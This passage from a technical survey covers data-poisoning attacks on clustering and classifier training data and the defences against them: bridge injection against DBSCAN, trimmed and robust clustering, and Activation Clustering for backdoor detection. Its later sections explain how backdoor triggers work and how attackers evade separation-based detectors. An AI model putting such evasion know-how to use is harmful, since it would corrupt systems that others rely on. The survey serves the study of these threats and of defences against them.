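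A second theorem addresses an attacker who knows the defender's distance measure only approximately. A point spills over if it is closer to c₂ than to c₁, so the proof has to show that the point's distance to c₂ minus its distance to c₁ is negative. It shows only that this difference is greater than some negative number, which allows spill-over but doesn't prove it.

### Attacks on centroid filters in classification

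Researchers have tested centroid filters against adaptive attackers much more thoroughly in classification than in clustering. In classification, each class has a centroid and the damage shows up as errors on test data. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) compares a filter that uses the true class centroids with one that estimates them from the poisoned data. Both filters remove points far from their class centroid, either in any direction or along the line between the two centroids. In a test on images of the digits 1 and 7, the attacker added 30% extra points. With the true centroids, the classifier's error provably stayed below about 7%, provided that the training data were representative and the filter removed little of importance. With estimated centroids, an attack raised the error to 40%. When the attacker added 5% or less, the classifier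 withstood attack even with estimated centroids.

A small fraction of contaminated data can still do harm. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, added 3% poisoned points and let the defender remove the most suspicious 5% of each class. They tried five filters, including the two based on centroids. Whichever filter the defender used, their attacks raised the error of a spam filter trained on Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and the error on film reviews from 12% to 29%. The faster of their methods took 27 seconds to find an attack that raised the spam error to 17%.

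The attacks combine two tactics. The attacker places her points close together, which defeats filters that detect isolated points. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't prevent this, because she can add a little random noise to the points. Tight grouping doesn't defeat centroid filters, because 3% of the data can't move a centroid much, so she also searches for the most damaging points within the cutoff. Assuming that the centroids stayed at their clean positions reduced the error she caused by only a few percentage points.

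The results varied between datasets. Such an attack raised the error on images of dogs and fish from 1% to 8% but had almost no effect on the digits 1 and 7. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of the film reviews to their many features, most of them irrelevant. This fits the shift bound, which loosens as features are added. Even when the distance filter misses the poisoned points, it limits the damage they can do. Koh and colleagues consider the filter essential because an attacker could change the classifier arbitrarily if there were no limit on distance.

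These error rates don't apply to clustering, which has no labels. Koh and colleagues' attacker also chooses a label for each point, and a wrong label on an ordinary-looking point can do a lot of harm. The spill-over attack already applies their approach to clustering by searching for the most harmful point within the limits of a distance test.

Later work on neural networks found similar weaknesses. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), an outlier filter removed 500 training images, of which 248 were poisoned, while random removal would have caught 200. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) traces such failures to the assumption that poisoned points lie far from clean ones.

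*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) compares each training image with the centroids of all the classes instead of using a fixed radius. It makes this comparison with statistics from inside a neural network, and keeps the image only if the nearest centroid belongs to the class on its label. Clustering has no equivalent of this test, because k-means assigns each point to its nearest centroid, so every injected point would pass.

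## Finding the points that bridge two clusters

Distance from the centroid is especially bad at detecting bridge points. Once a bridge has merged two equal clusters, their shared centroid lies on the bridge, so a distance test flags genuine points first.

A score averaged over a whole clustering barely changes when a bridge merges two clusters, because so few points are affected. Crussell and Kegelmeyer tested their attack on a sample of 1,394 Android apps in 273 clusters, or about five apps per cluster. Even if a bridge merged two average clusters and lowered the silhouette of all ten apps by 1, the mean over the genuine apps would fall by only about 0.007. DBCV is also an average, so it dilutes the change in much the same way.

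Whether DBSCAN joins two clusters depends much more on local distances between points. *Connecting the Dots* (Beer, Draganov and colleagues, 2023) starts from the minimax distance. Every path between two points that moves from one data point to the next has a longest step, and the minimax distance is the length of the shortest of these longest steps. If an empty gap of 9 separates two clusters, the minimax distance across it is 9. Eight points injected across the gap, spaced 1 apart, reduce it to 1, however many genuine points there are. A defender looking for bridges therefore does better to examine each point together with its neighbours.

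### Merging clusters of apps

AnDarwin represents each app as a set of features, each standing for a group of similar pieces of code. It compares two apps by their Jaccard similarity, the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two apps are neighbours if their similarity is at least a threshold T, and DBSCAN builds clusters from these neighbours. When a cluster contains apps by more than one author, at least one author has presumably copied from another.

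Crussell and Kegelmeyer call their attack a confidence attack because the attacker wants the defender to lose confidence in the tool or waste time on false alarms. The attacker picks two clusters, injects a chain of made-up apps between them, and repeats this until she has merged as many clusters as she wants. She can make these apps because AnDarwin analyses code without running it, so an app can include features it never uses.

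Even a small number of merges greatly reduced the accuracy of plagiarism detection, because merging clusters groups many unrelated apps together. For example, ten clusters of five apps contain 100 pairs that share a cluster. Nine bridges turn them into one cluster of 50 apps with 1,225 pairs, so 1,125 pairs of unrelated apps look like possible copies.

The damage also depends on the order in which the attacker merges clusters. Crussell and Kegelmeyer plotted it for up to about 1,200 injected apps under several rules for choosing clusters, including at random, by size and by similarity. When the attacker started with the clusters that held the most original apps, accuracy fell much faster than in their main test of the remedy described below. The adjusted Rand index fell much more under the attacks than adjusted mutual information did, so reporting only adjusted mutual information would understate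 the damage.

They also checked whether a bridge ever merged a third cluster by accident, and found no case of it. Such merges are unlikely because app features are sparse. In denser data, accidental merges might happen more often and reduce the attacker's work.

### How many injected apps a bridge needs

Suppose two apps have 90 features each and none in common, and T is 0.8. The attacker copies the first app and replaces 10 of its features with 10 from the second. The copy and the original share 80 features out of 100, so their similarity is exactly 0.8. She then does the same to the copy. The ninth replacement produces the second app itself, so the bridge needs eight injected apps. In general, each step can replace a share (1 − T)/(1 + T) of the features, and the number of injected apps is

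(1 + T)/(1 − T) − 1.

This is an upper bound. Apps that already share features need a shorter bridge, and the attacker also needs a few fewer injected apps if she adds features from the second app before dropping those of the first. In the example, six injected apps are then enough.

The formula assumes two apps of similar size. Crussell and Kegelmeyer explain in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit, Supplementary Material* that when the apps differ greatly in size, the attacker first injects a series of apps that starts from the smaller one and adds features from the larger. The length of this series grows only with the logarithm of the size ratio.

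The bound also assumes a MinPts of 2 or 3, counting the app itself. Every injected app is then a core point, because it has a neighbour on each side. With a MinPts of 5, each one needs two neighbours on each side. The attacker can now replace only 5 of the 90 features at a time, and the bridge takes 17 apps. Crussell and Kegelmeyer get nearly the same answer by putting

T′ = T^(2/(MinPts − 1))

in place of T. For a MinPts of 5 this is the square root of 0.8, which gives 16.9. The attacker may need up to ten more apps if the genuine apps at the two ends aren't core points already.

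| T | MinPts | Injected apps per bridge | Features a copy can replace and still be a neighbour | Smallest possible cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 11% | 2 apps |
| 0.8 | 5 | 17 | 11% | 5 apps |
| 0.9 | 2 | 18 | 5% | 2 apps |
| 0.9 | 5 | 37 | 5% | 5 apps |

A defender can make bridges harder to build by raising T or MinPts, but Crussell and Kegelmeyer warn that she may then miss real plagiarism. Raising T from 0.8 to 0.9 forces the attacker to use ten more apps per bridge, but it also halves the changes a plagiarist has to make to escape detection. A MinPts of 5 is worse for catching plagiarism, because an app and its only copy can no longer form a cluster. In a sample that averages five apps per cluster, many clusters would probably disappear.

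Raising MinPts, the number of neighbours required, seems more worthwhile against random noise than against an attacker. Beer and colleagues simulated two bell-shaped clusters and made them wider until stray points connected them. The higher they set MinPts, the wider the clusters could become before they merged. Stray points rarely form a dense chain by chance, but an attacker builds one on purpose, and the number of points she needs rises only roughly in proportion to MinPts.

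### Training a classifier on staged attacks

Crussell and Kegelmeyer's own remedy is to try to remove the injected apps, without changing DBSCAN's settings. The defender stages the attack herself on apps she believes are genuine, so she knows which apps are injected. For each app, she computes several outlier measures, which quantify how unusual it is. These measures are meant to be independent of the clustering problem, so that corrupted clusters don't corrupt the detector too. She trains a classifier to recognise injected apps from these measures, applies it to the suspect data, removes the apps it flags and clusters the rest again.

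To test this, they split the apps into two sets, staged attacks on both, trained on one and tested on the other. The defender has to guess how many merges to stage in training, so they varied that number from 5 to 110 and the attacker's actual number up to 105. The remedy worked as long as the defender assumed fewer merges than the attacker had made. They were surprised that training with as few as five assumed merges restored plagiarism detection almost completely.

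Five merges at a T of 0.8 give the classifier at most 40 injected apps to learn from. That may be enough because the attacker builds every bridge the same way. Assuming too many merges could make the classifier mislabel genuine apps as injected and remove them. Both explanations are guesses.

Good recovery also doesn't require the classifier to find every injected app. Removing any one app from the bridge of eight leaves its two neighbours with a similarity of only 0.64, and the clusters separate. The remaining injected apps stay attached to one cluster or the other. Near-perfect plagiarism detection is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the classifier can identify injected points.

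When the attacker merged the clusters with the most original apps first, recovery was less stable at higher numbers of merges, even though the defender had trained on the same merge order. Crussell and Kegelmeyer left the case where the defender trains on a different order to future work. They call it more realistic because a defender is unlikely to know the attacker's strategy. An adaptive attacker would also choose apps that the classifier accepts, and could space them irregularly or put them closer together so that removing one doesn't break the bridge.

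The remedy also needs genuine apps for its training set. Crussell and Kegelmeyer stress that analysts usually cluster "found data" of uncertain origin. If the training apps already include injected bridges, the classifier learns to treat them as normal.

### The shape of a chain

A defender may be able to recognise a chain without any training, because it is thin. Held, Beer and Seidl (2019), in *Chain-detection for DBSCAN*, look at the points within DBSCAN's radius of each point and measure how widely they spread in each direction. They use principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest spread. Let d be the number of dimensions, and λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_d the shares of the variance in those directions, which add up to 1. To look for chains of dimension c, where c is 1 for a thin line, they compute

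ē = (λ_{c+1} + … + λ_d) × d/(d − c).

The score is 0 if the neighbours lie exactly on a line (for c = 1) and 1 if they spread equally in all directions. Points that score at or below a chosen cutoff become candidates.

The algorithm sets the candidates aside, runs DBSCAN on the other points, and adds any that are now labeled as noise to the candidates. The algorithm then clusters the candidates on their own and keeps each resulting group only if it touches two different clusters among the remaining points. This check excludes thin tails that touch only one cluster, since removing them would not separate any clusters.

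Held and colleagues tried the algorithm on the locations of traffic accidents reported in Great Britain from 2014 to 2016. DBSCAN had joined London to its suburbs, and Liverpool to Manchester, through accidents on the roads between them. With a cutoff of 0.2, the algorithm separated Liverpool from Manchester and most of the suburbs from London. The evidence consists of maps, with no known correct clustering to compare them against. Held and colleagues had also chosen DBSCAN's settings by trial and error so that the London cluster would contain chains.

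These chains consist of real accidents on the roads, so a defender who deleted every chain would lose valid data. The algorithm finds thin connections, but the defender would need other evidence to decide whether someone had injected them.

An adaptive attacker could evade the test without injecting any more points. In a straight two-dimensional chain with points half a radius apart, each point has two neighbours on either side, and the chain scores 0. If the attacker shifts alternate points to opposite sides by a quarter of the radius, the score rises to 0.21, just above the cutoff, and DBSCAN still joins the clusters when MinPts is 5 or less. Raising the cutoff to 0.4 would not help much, since a shift of 0.4 of the radius gives a score of 0.47.

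Very short bridges escape detection for another reason. The candidates must be numerous enough to form a cluster of their own, with the same radius and MinPts as before. In a narrow gap, one injected point with plenty of genuine neighbours on each side can join two clusters. The algorithm may well mark this point as a candidate, but it treats a lone candidate as noise and returns it to the ordinary points, where it joins the clusters again. Biggio and colleagues use a similar bridge against single linkage, placing one point midway along the shortest connection between two clusters.

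### Thinner than its surroundings

A bridge usually crosses a region with few points, so local density offers another test. The local outlier factor, which Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues introduced, measures how much sparser a point's surroundings are than those of its neighbours.

*Density-based Clustering by Means of Bridge Point Identification* (Colomba, Cagliero and Garza, 2023) uses the local outlier factor to find the borders between clusters. It uses "bridge point" in a different sense, for any point that has a member of another true cluster among its nearest neighbours. These are mostly genuine points at the edges of clusters that lie close together. The local outlier factor found more than three quarters of them on about 70% of the paper's 45 benchmark datasets.

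It also flagged many others, because their setting always marks 20% of the data. If an attacker added 72 apps to the sample of 1,394, enough for nine bridges at a T of 0.8, the test would flag 293 apps, at least 221 of them genuine.

Colomba and colleagues reduce the harm from these false alarms by keeping the flagged points. Their method links each point to its nearest neighbours, cuts every link of a flagged point except the one to its closest neighbour, and treats each connected group as a cluster. A genuine point that the test flags by mistake therefore usually stays in a sensible cluster. The method's average adjusted Rand index was 0.738, compared with 0.645 for HDBSCAN.

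One of the datasets resembles an attack because a few points in a row link two pairs of clusters. The method separated both pairs, while DBSCAN and HDBSCAN each left at least one pair joined. However, the row was part of a standard benchmark and wasn't designed to evade detection. In a long, evenly spaced chain, the middle points look ordinary because their neighbours are equally sparse. The ends stand out where the chain meets a dense cluster, unless the attacker injects more points to make the density change gradually.

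None of these tests has been tried against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker might borrow the approach of *CamoDocs* (2026), which, in a related task, spreads poisoned documents out so that they resemble background noise. A filter based on DBSCAN removed none of them. The HDBSCAN attack in *Sonic* pushes altered points towards the nearest member of another cluster, which encourages the clusters to merge, but the experiments measured damage and did not include a detector. On the digit images, changing more points did more harm than changing a few points by a larger amount. This could make the attack hard for a local test to detect, because an attacker can alter many points that each look only slightly unusual.

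## Clustering methods that limit the effect of injected points

A defender who can't find the injected points can still choose a clustering method that limits their effect. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues proposed research on theoretical bounds for the effect of single attack points. Statisticians had already proved such bounds for outliers, some of which hold wherever the outliers lie.

### One injected point against k-means

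If an attacker adds a point at 1,000 to the earlier example's genuine points, 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, the best k-means solution with two clusters gives the injected point its own cluster and merges the six genuine points, for a total squared distance of 154. Keeping the genuine groups separate would put 1,000 in a cluster with 10, 11 and 12 and raise the total above 700,000. Any injected point above about 25 also causes the genuine groups to merge.

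Medians resist outliers better than means within a single cluster, but they hardly help here. K-medians, which minimises the sum of ordinary distances to each cluster's median, merges the genuine groups once the injected point passes 37. *A general trimming approach to robust Cluster Analysis* (García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2008) reports that García-Escudero and Gordaliza showed in 1999 that trimming makes k-means more robust than changes like the switch from means to medians do.

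The breakdown point measures this fragility. *Breakdown points for maximum likelihood estimators of location-scale mixtures* (Hennig, 2004) defines it, for a dataset of n points, as the smallest fraction g/(n + g) for which g added points can push the estimate beyond any bound. As the injected point moves farther out, its centre moves with it, so k-means has a breakdown point of 1/(n + 1), or 1/7 in the example.

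Gallegos and Ritter (2005), in *A robust method for cluster analysis*, define the breakdown point by counting replaced points instead of added ones, and they distinguish three versions of it. The individual breakdown point applies to one dataset. The universal breakdown point is the lowest value over all datasets, and the restricted breakdown point is the lowest value over datasets with a particular structure, such as well-separated clusters.

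### Discarding the worst-fitting points

Cuesta-Albertos, Gordaliza and Matrán introduced trimmed k-means in 1997. It works like k-means but discards a fixed share α of the points, those farthest from their centres, before each update of the centres. With one point trimmed, the best solution in the example discards the point at 1,000 and recovers the two genuine groups, with a total squared distance of 4. If the injected point were instead a single bridge point at 5, the best solution would discard that point.

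Trimmed k-means suits round clusters of similar width. TCLUST, the method that García-Escudero and colleagues proposed in 2008, allows clusters of different sizes, shapes and orientations. It looks for the shares πⱼ, means μⱼ and covariance matrices Σⱼ that maximise

Σⱼ Σᵢ∈Rⱼ log(πⱼ φ(xᵢ; μⱼ, Σⱼ)),

where φ is the Gaussian density and Rⱼ holds the retained points of cluster j. The algorithm works as follows:

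1. Choose random starting values for the shares, means and covariance matrices.
2. Score every point by the largest value of πⱼφ over the clusters, and discard the share α with the lowest scores.
3. Assign each remaining point to the cluster that gave it its score.
4. Re-estimate each cluster's share, mean and covariance matrix from its points.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then try other starting values and keep the best result.

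Step 2 scores all the points each time, so a point discarded in one round can return in the next.

TCLUST also needs a limit on how much the clusters may differ in spread. Without one, a cluster could shrink onto a few nearly identical points, where the density and therefore the objective grow without bound. An attacker could supply such points. To prevent this, the user sets a constant c, and step 4 adjusts the covariance matrices so that the largest variance in any direction of any cluster is at most c times the smallest. With a single cluster and a large c, TCLUST becomes the minimum covariance determinant, as *Extending TCLUST to higher dimensions* (2026) points out.

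### The wrong share or the wrong number of clusters

If the defender trims too few points, one remaining outlier can do as much damage as all of them. For example, if the injected points are at 1,000 and 2,000 and only one is trimmed, the other still takes up a cluster and the genuine groups merge. Trimming too many discards genuine points, but Gallegos and Ritter found that the estimated means and covariance matrix change little as long as the method doesn't keep too many points. When the right number to trim is uncertain, trimming more is therefore safer, unless some genuine clusters are small.

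Trimming can remove a small genuine cluster whole. Suppose the genuine points are 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, and an attacker injects three points at 100. The defender guesses the number of injected points correctly, so asks for two clusters and trims three points. Discarding the injected points leaves a total squared distance to the centroids of 4, while discarding 10, 11 and 12 leaves a total of 2. Trimmed k-means minimizes this total, so it deletes a genuine cluster and keeps the injected one.

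The number of clusters also affects whether trimming removes the injected point. Suppose the single injected point is at 1,000, and the defender trims one point but asks for three clusters. Discarding 1,000 and splitting 2 from {0, 1} gives a total of 2.5, but so does keeping 1,000 as its own cluster and discarding 12, so the method could return either solution.

In *Choice of trimming proportion and number of clusters in robust clustering*, García-Escudero, Hennig and colleagues (2023) treat α, the number of clusters k and the limit c as interdependent. For a fixed c, they compute the best value of the TCLUST objective for many combinations of α and k. If adding a cluster barely improves the objective at a given α, then k clusters are probably enough at that level of trimming. Since random variation also produces small improvements, they use simulated data to judge which improvements matter.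 The procedure produces a short list of sensible solutions for the user to choose from. It is designed for ordinary outliers, and an attacker's points would also influence the list.

### How separation raises the breakdown point

Gallegos and Ritter study a trimmed method that assumes all clusters have the same covariance matrix. It keeps r of the n points and makes the determinant of their pooled scatter matrix as small as possible. (The scatter matrix adds up the squares and products of the points' deviations from their cluster means.)

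Their first theorem shows that with two or more clusters, the universal breakdown point for the means is 2/n, however many points the method trims. The proof uses a dataset whose genuine points form one cluster plus some isolated points. The attacker replaces two points of that cluster with a tight, distant pair. The pair forms its own cluster, and the method trims isolated genuine points instead.

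The second theorem excludes such datasets by requiring separation. Let D² be the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance between the means of any two groups of points taken from different genuine clusters. Let V_max be the largest determinant of a pooled scatter matrix that the genuine clusters can produce, and V_min the smallest determinant for a sufficiently large part of one cluster. The condition is

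D² > 2 V_max / V_min.

The method trims t = n − r points. The means survive any t replacements if the genuine data meet this condition, every cluster has more than 2t points, and r is large enough. The size requirement prevents the failure in the example with three points at 100. Even if the attacker replaces t points in one cluster, more than t genuine points remain there, so trimming can't remove them all. The guarantee doesn't extend to t + 1 replacements, because the method must then keep at least one injected point.

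Gallegos and Ritter illustrate the theorems with two clusters of five points, spaced 1 apart within each cluster, and trim two points. The second theorem guarantees that the means survive two replacements if the gap between the clusters exceeds 20. They calculate directly that a gap of about 1.2 is enough, so the theorem's condition is much stricter than necessary in this example.

The requirement on r is harder to meet when there are many features. For g clusters and d features, 2r − n must exceed g(g − 1)d. The three clean digit clusters of Biggio and colleagues have 784 pixels per image, so they would need more than 4,704 images, but they contained only 990.

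Even where the theorem applies, it only guarantees that the cluster means can't move arbitrarily far. Injected points within the range of the genuine data can't cause this kind of breakdown, but they may still rearrange the clusters.

### Whether a particular cluster survives

Hennig's 2004 paper also defines breakdown by cluster membership. Compare an original cluster C with a cluster D found after the injection, counting only the genuine points:

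γ(C, D) = 2|C ∩ D| / (|C| + |D|).

γ is 1 if the two clusters are identical and 0 if they share no points. C breaks down if its most similar new cluster has a γ of 2/3 or less. (The printed formula takes the minimum over the new clusters, but it is clear from the text that it should be the maximum.) The classification breakdown point of C is the smallest g/(n + g) for which g added points can make C break down. In the k-means example, {0, 1, 2} ends up in a cluster of six genuine points, so γ is 6/9, exactly 2/3, and both genuine groups break down.

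Hennig developed this idea into the dissolution point in 2008, using the Jaccard index. A γ of 2/3 corresponds to a Jaccard index of 1/2. Hennig explained in 2023 that dissolution applies to each cluster separately and works for methods that estimate no parameters or choose the number of clusters themselves. If the number of clusters falls from K to L, at least K − L of the original clusters dissolve.

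A related property is isolation robustness, which means that a given number of added points can't join clusters that lie far enough apart. K-means with a fixed k lacks it, since a single point can merge two clusters at any distance if that point lies much farther away still. Single linkage with a fixed cut height h has it, because each link can span at most h, so g bridge points can't cross a gap wider than (g + 1)h. The attacks on malware clustering are consistent with this bound, since many of the gaps there were narrow enough to cross with one point.

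Hennig compared mixture models on two clusters of 25 points, centred at 0 and 5, with standard deviations of about 1. Some of the models replace the Gaussian distribution with a t-distribution, which has heavier tails, especially with few degrees of freedom. Others add a noise component, a flat distribution meant to absorb outliers.

| Method | Injected points that destroy the two-cluster result |
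|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture, two components | One at about 15 |
| Mixture of t-distributions, 3 degrees of freedom | One at about 800 |
| Mixture of t-distributions, 1 degree of freedom | One at about 3.8 million |
| Gaussian mixture, noise spread over the range of the data | One at about 35 million |
| Gaussian mixture, noise with a density fixed in advance | Three at 50 |
| Gaussian mixture, number of components chosen by BIC | 13 spaced evenly from 1.8 to 3.2, or over 650,000 distant ones |

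The first four methods are all vulnerable to remote points, although a range check would easily find a point at 800. Noise spread over the range of the data fails because a remote point stretches the range and lowers the noise density. An attacker can't lower the density when it is fixed, and the fixed-density method also becomes more robust when the clusters are farther apart. When Hennig moved the second cluster to 50, it took at least 11 distant points to destroy the result.

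Letting BIC choose the number of components makes distant points almost harmless, because they can form their own components. The 13 points between the clusters, which make up about 21% of the data and lie well within its range, are more dangerous. Hennig found no smaller set with the same effect but didn't rule one out.

In another example, the two clusters had 45 and 5 points. The attack injected six points, two identical copies of each of three members of the smaller cluster. The model selected by BIC then split that cluster into four components, one for each stack of three identical points and one for the other two genuine points. No mean moved far, so the ordinary breakdown point would not reflect this attack.

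### A guarantee for median-based clustering

*Adversarially robust clustering with optimality guarantees* (Jana, Yang and Kulkarni, 2024) bounds the number of genuine points put in the wrong cluster when an attacker sees all the data and then adds points anywhere. The algorithm assigns each point to the nearest centre by Euclidean distance, as k-means does, but updates each centre to the median of each feature over the points in its cluster.

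Let σ measure the spread of each cluster, whose tails must be no heavier than a Gaussian's, and let Δ be the smallest distance between two true centres. The signal-to-noise ratio is SNR = Δ/(2σ). The smallest cluster contains a share α of the n genuine points, and the attacker adds nα(1 − δ) points, slightly fewer than that cluster holds if δ is small. With d features, the theorem requires

√δ · SNR · √(α/d) > C

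for some constant C. The starting clustering must also be roughly right, with clearly more than half of each cluster labelled correctly, or every starting centre closer to the true one than about half of Δ. From the second round on, the share of mislabelled genuine points is then, with high probability, at most about

exp(−SNR²/2).

No method can improve on this rate, even without injected points. The tolerated number of injected points is also close to the maximum, since an attacker who adds more points than the smallest cluster holds can control that cluster's median.

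The starting condition explains how this algorithm can succeed even though the k-medians objective favours merging the genuine groups in the earlier example. If the centres start at 1 and 11, the injected point at 1,000 joins 10, 11 and 12. The median of that cluster is between 11 and 12, so the groups stay separate. The mean would be about 258, and all three genuine points would then move to the other cluster. But if one centre starts at 1,000, it stays there, and the median-based algorithm merges the genuine groups too. Jana and colleagues don't provide a robust way to choose the starting centres.

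Their experiments don't test the worst case, because none of the added points came from an attacker searching for the most harmful positions. In the main simulations, they drew four clusters of 100 points with ten features and added up to 80 random outliers, repeating each setting 5,000 times. K-means did well when there were no outliers or when the outliers had little spread. As the number of outliers grew, the median-based algorithm made fewer errors than k-means. It also did best on images of the letters A, C and F with images of other letters added, and in most of the tests on handwritten digits.

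The theorem may not cover these simulations. The experiments place four centres on a sphere of radius 5, so the closest two can be at most 8.2 apart. With σ = 2 and 80 outliers, the theorem's condition would hold only if C were below about 0.14, and the paper gives no value for C.

### Other attacks and other conditions

The guarantees above cover added or replaced points. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) considers an attacker who may alter every point, but only by a limited amount. If the clusters are well separated, a modified k-means algorithm approximately recovers them and their centres. Some error in the centres is unavoidable, because an attacker who shifts every point slightly in the same direction also shifts the centres.

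For hierarchical clustering, *Robust Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) uses a condition on each point's nearest neighbours instead of the distance between centres. In its counterexample, every point has one neighbour from another group that looks identical to it. Single, average and complete linkage join these pairs first and produce clusters with very high error. The paper's own linkage algorithm succeeds on such data.

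*When is Clustering Perturbation Robust?* (2016) proves that no clustering algorithm can withstand perturbed distances on all data without violating more basic requirements. It also shows that the robustness of k-means increases in proportion to the amount of cluster structure in the data.

The conditions are often hard to meet. According to *Computational Feasibility of Clustering under Clusterability Assumptions* (2015), almost all the proposed definitions of clusterable data imply that the vast majority of points lie in compact, very widely separated clusters. The text messages mentioned earlier have a mean silhouette of 0.099, so they are unlikely to meet these definitions.

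### Why a good index value is not enough

Gallegos and Ritter note that the ratio of the two sides of their separation condition is a validity measure that combines compactness with separation. A defender cannot rely on the guarantee just because a validity index has a good value, since the condition applies to the genuine clusters before the attack and she computes the index on contaminated data.

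In the example with three points at 100, trimmed k-means discards 10, 11 and 12, and the remaining six points have a mean silhouette of 0.993, compared with 0.866 for the clean data. The value is this high because one of the two clusters consists of injected points. An index calculated after trimming, like the one proposed by Baragilly and Gabr, has the same problem.

To use the guarantee, the defender needs both evidence from another source about the genuine data and a limit on how many points an attacker could have injected. Even without the separation condition, if there are at most m injected points, any cluster with more than m points must contain genuine data. In the example, m is 3 and both clusters have three points, so either could consist entirely of injected points.

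### Outliers or a small cluster

A high breakdown point isn't always desirable. Hennig argued in 2023 that a method able to ignore 20% of the data will also ignore a genuine cluster that holds 10%. García-Escudero and colleagues gave an example in 2008 with three Gaussian clusters, where the most spread-out cluster held 10% of the points. TCLUST discards that cluster as noise when set to two clusters and 10% trimming, but keeps it when set to three clusters, no trimming and c = 50.

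Hennig considers several rules for telling outliers from clusters and finds problems with each. A minimum size is easy to interpret, but a cluster of one point isn't necessarily invalid. A minimum density would exclude widely spread Gaussian clusters. Requiring outliers to be farther from the clusters than the clusters are from one another conflicts with the usual view that strong separation is a sign of a good cluster. He concludes that the data can't determine which points are outliers and that the user has to decide, for example by choosing the smallest group that counts as a cluster. Methods that seem to need no such decision have it built into their default settings.

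Stability measures such as the adjusted Rand index treat a set of discarded points like any other cluster, and Hennig knew of no measure in use that handled it separately. Anyone comparing trimmed clusterings before and after an attack therefore has to decide how to count genuine points that the method discards.

The minimum cluster size also affects how easily an attacker can create a cluster. If the defender accepts any group of at least 50 points, an attacker can create a cluster by injecting 50 similar points. If she raises the minimum to 500, the attacker needs more points, but a new malware family with 200 samples will be treated as noise.

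## Cluster tests on learned representations and classifier training data

Most research that uses cluster scores directly to detect injected data is on classification, where every training example has a label. The defender checks whether the examples with a given label form one group or two. If an attacker has added examples to that class, those examples may form the second group.

Many of these tests are meant to detect backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless its input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. One attack in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* uses pictures of stop signs with sticky notes on them, labelled as speed limits. A network trained on these pictures still recognises ordinary stop signs but classifies those with a sticky note as speed limits. Its accuracy on ordinary test images stays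 high, so measuring accuracy doesn't reveal the attack.

### Splitting a class in two

Activation Clustering, the method that the 2018 paper introduced, works as follows:

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through the network and record its activations, the numbers that the last hidden layer computes before the network picks a class.
3. Separate the examples by label and reduce each one's activations to ten numbers, using independent component analysis (which rewrites data as a few statistically independent signals).
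4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means.
5. Decide whether either cluster consists of injected examples.

The idea is that an injected stop sign and a genuine speed limit sign get the same label for different reasons. The network relies on the features of a stop sign plus a sticky note for the injected sign, and on the features of a speed limit sign for the genuine one. Because it must also distinguish ordinary stop signs from speed limit signs, its activations for the injected and genuine signs should differ.

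K-means returns two clusters even when no one has injected data, so the method depends on step 5, for which the paper tries three rules. The first flags the smaller cluster if it holds no more of the class than the attacker could have injected. The second flags the smaller cluster if the mean silhouette is above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, since a high silhouette is suspicious in this setting. The third, reclassification, retrains the network without the cluster and uses it to classify the removed examples. If l of them get their original label and p get the most common other label, the rule flags the cluster when l/p is below 1.

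The paper computed all three quantities for ten classes of digits, road signs and film reviews, with and without injected examples.

| Quantity | Ten classes with injected examples | Same classes without |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the class in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Mean silhouette | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| l/p after retraining | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 315 |

Only reclassification separates clean classes from those with injected examples by a wide margin. Their silhouette scores overlap. A threshold of 0.12 would catch eight of the ten attacks without a false alarm, but nobody could have known to choose that value beforehand. The paper states that every class scored higher with injected examples than without, yet the class of warning signs, which had the largest injected share (30%), scored 0.09 both times. The size rule separates the two columns by only one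 percentage point, and an attacker who supplied 40% of a class would produce the fairly even split that the rule treats as a sign of clean data.

With 10% of each digit class injected, k-means correctly separated 99.97% of the images into injected and original. It made no mistakes on road signs with 15% or 33% injected, or on film reviews with 10%. Accuracy stayed near 100% when a single class combined the digits 7, 8 and 9, and the injected images came from 4, 5 and 6.

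A defender can also inspect the clusters' contents. In the film review test, the attacker had added the signature "-travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The negative class split into clusters of 4,798 and 479 reviews, and an automatic summary of the smaller cluster listed the signature among its main words, along with "good" and "fun".

These results date from 2018 and come from attackers who made no attempt to evade the test.

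### When injected and genuine examples do not separate

Activation Clustering assumes that injected and genuine examples of a class lie apart in the network's activations. The 2018 paper argues that an attacker would find this separation hard to prevent, because she controls neither the network's design nor its training, and that there is no obvious way around the defence.

Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, describe attacks that got past existing defences relying on separation, much as attacks designed around centroid filters got past those filters. The attacker adds the trigger to some examples but leaves their labels correct, so the network can't rely on the trigger alone to predict the target class. The attacker also varies the trigger and uses a weaker form of it in training than on the finished model, which spreads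 out the injected examples.

Activation Clustering can also fail against an attacker who isn't trying to defeat it. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification System* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 85,511 one-second recordings of spoken words. The attacker took 10% of the recordings in a class of miscellaneous words, added a quiet clap to each and labelled them "left". Activation Clustering removed 4% of the injected recordings and 24% of the genuine ones, which is worse than removing recordings at random.

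Thebaud and colleagues suggest that the method works poorly when the trigger is a quiet sound laid over a recording rather than a few replaced pixels in an image. Another possible cause is that the attacker injected about 5,400 recordings into a class with only 3,577 genuine ones. Even if k-means had separated the two groups perfectly, the genuine recordings would have formed the smaller cluster, although injected recordings made up only about 6% of the whole dataset.

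### Labels that do not fit their surroundings

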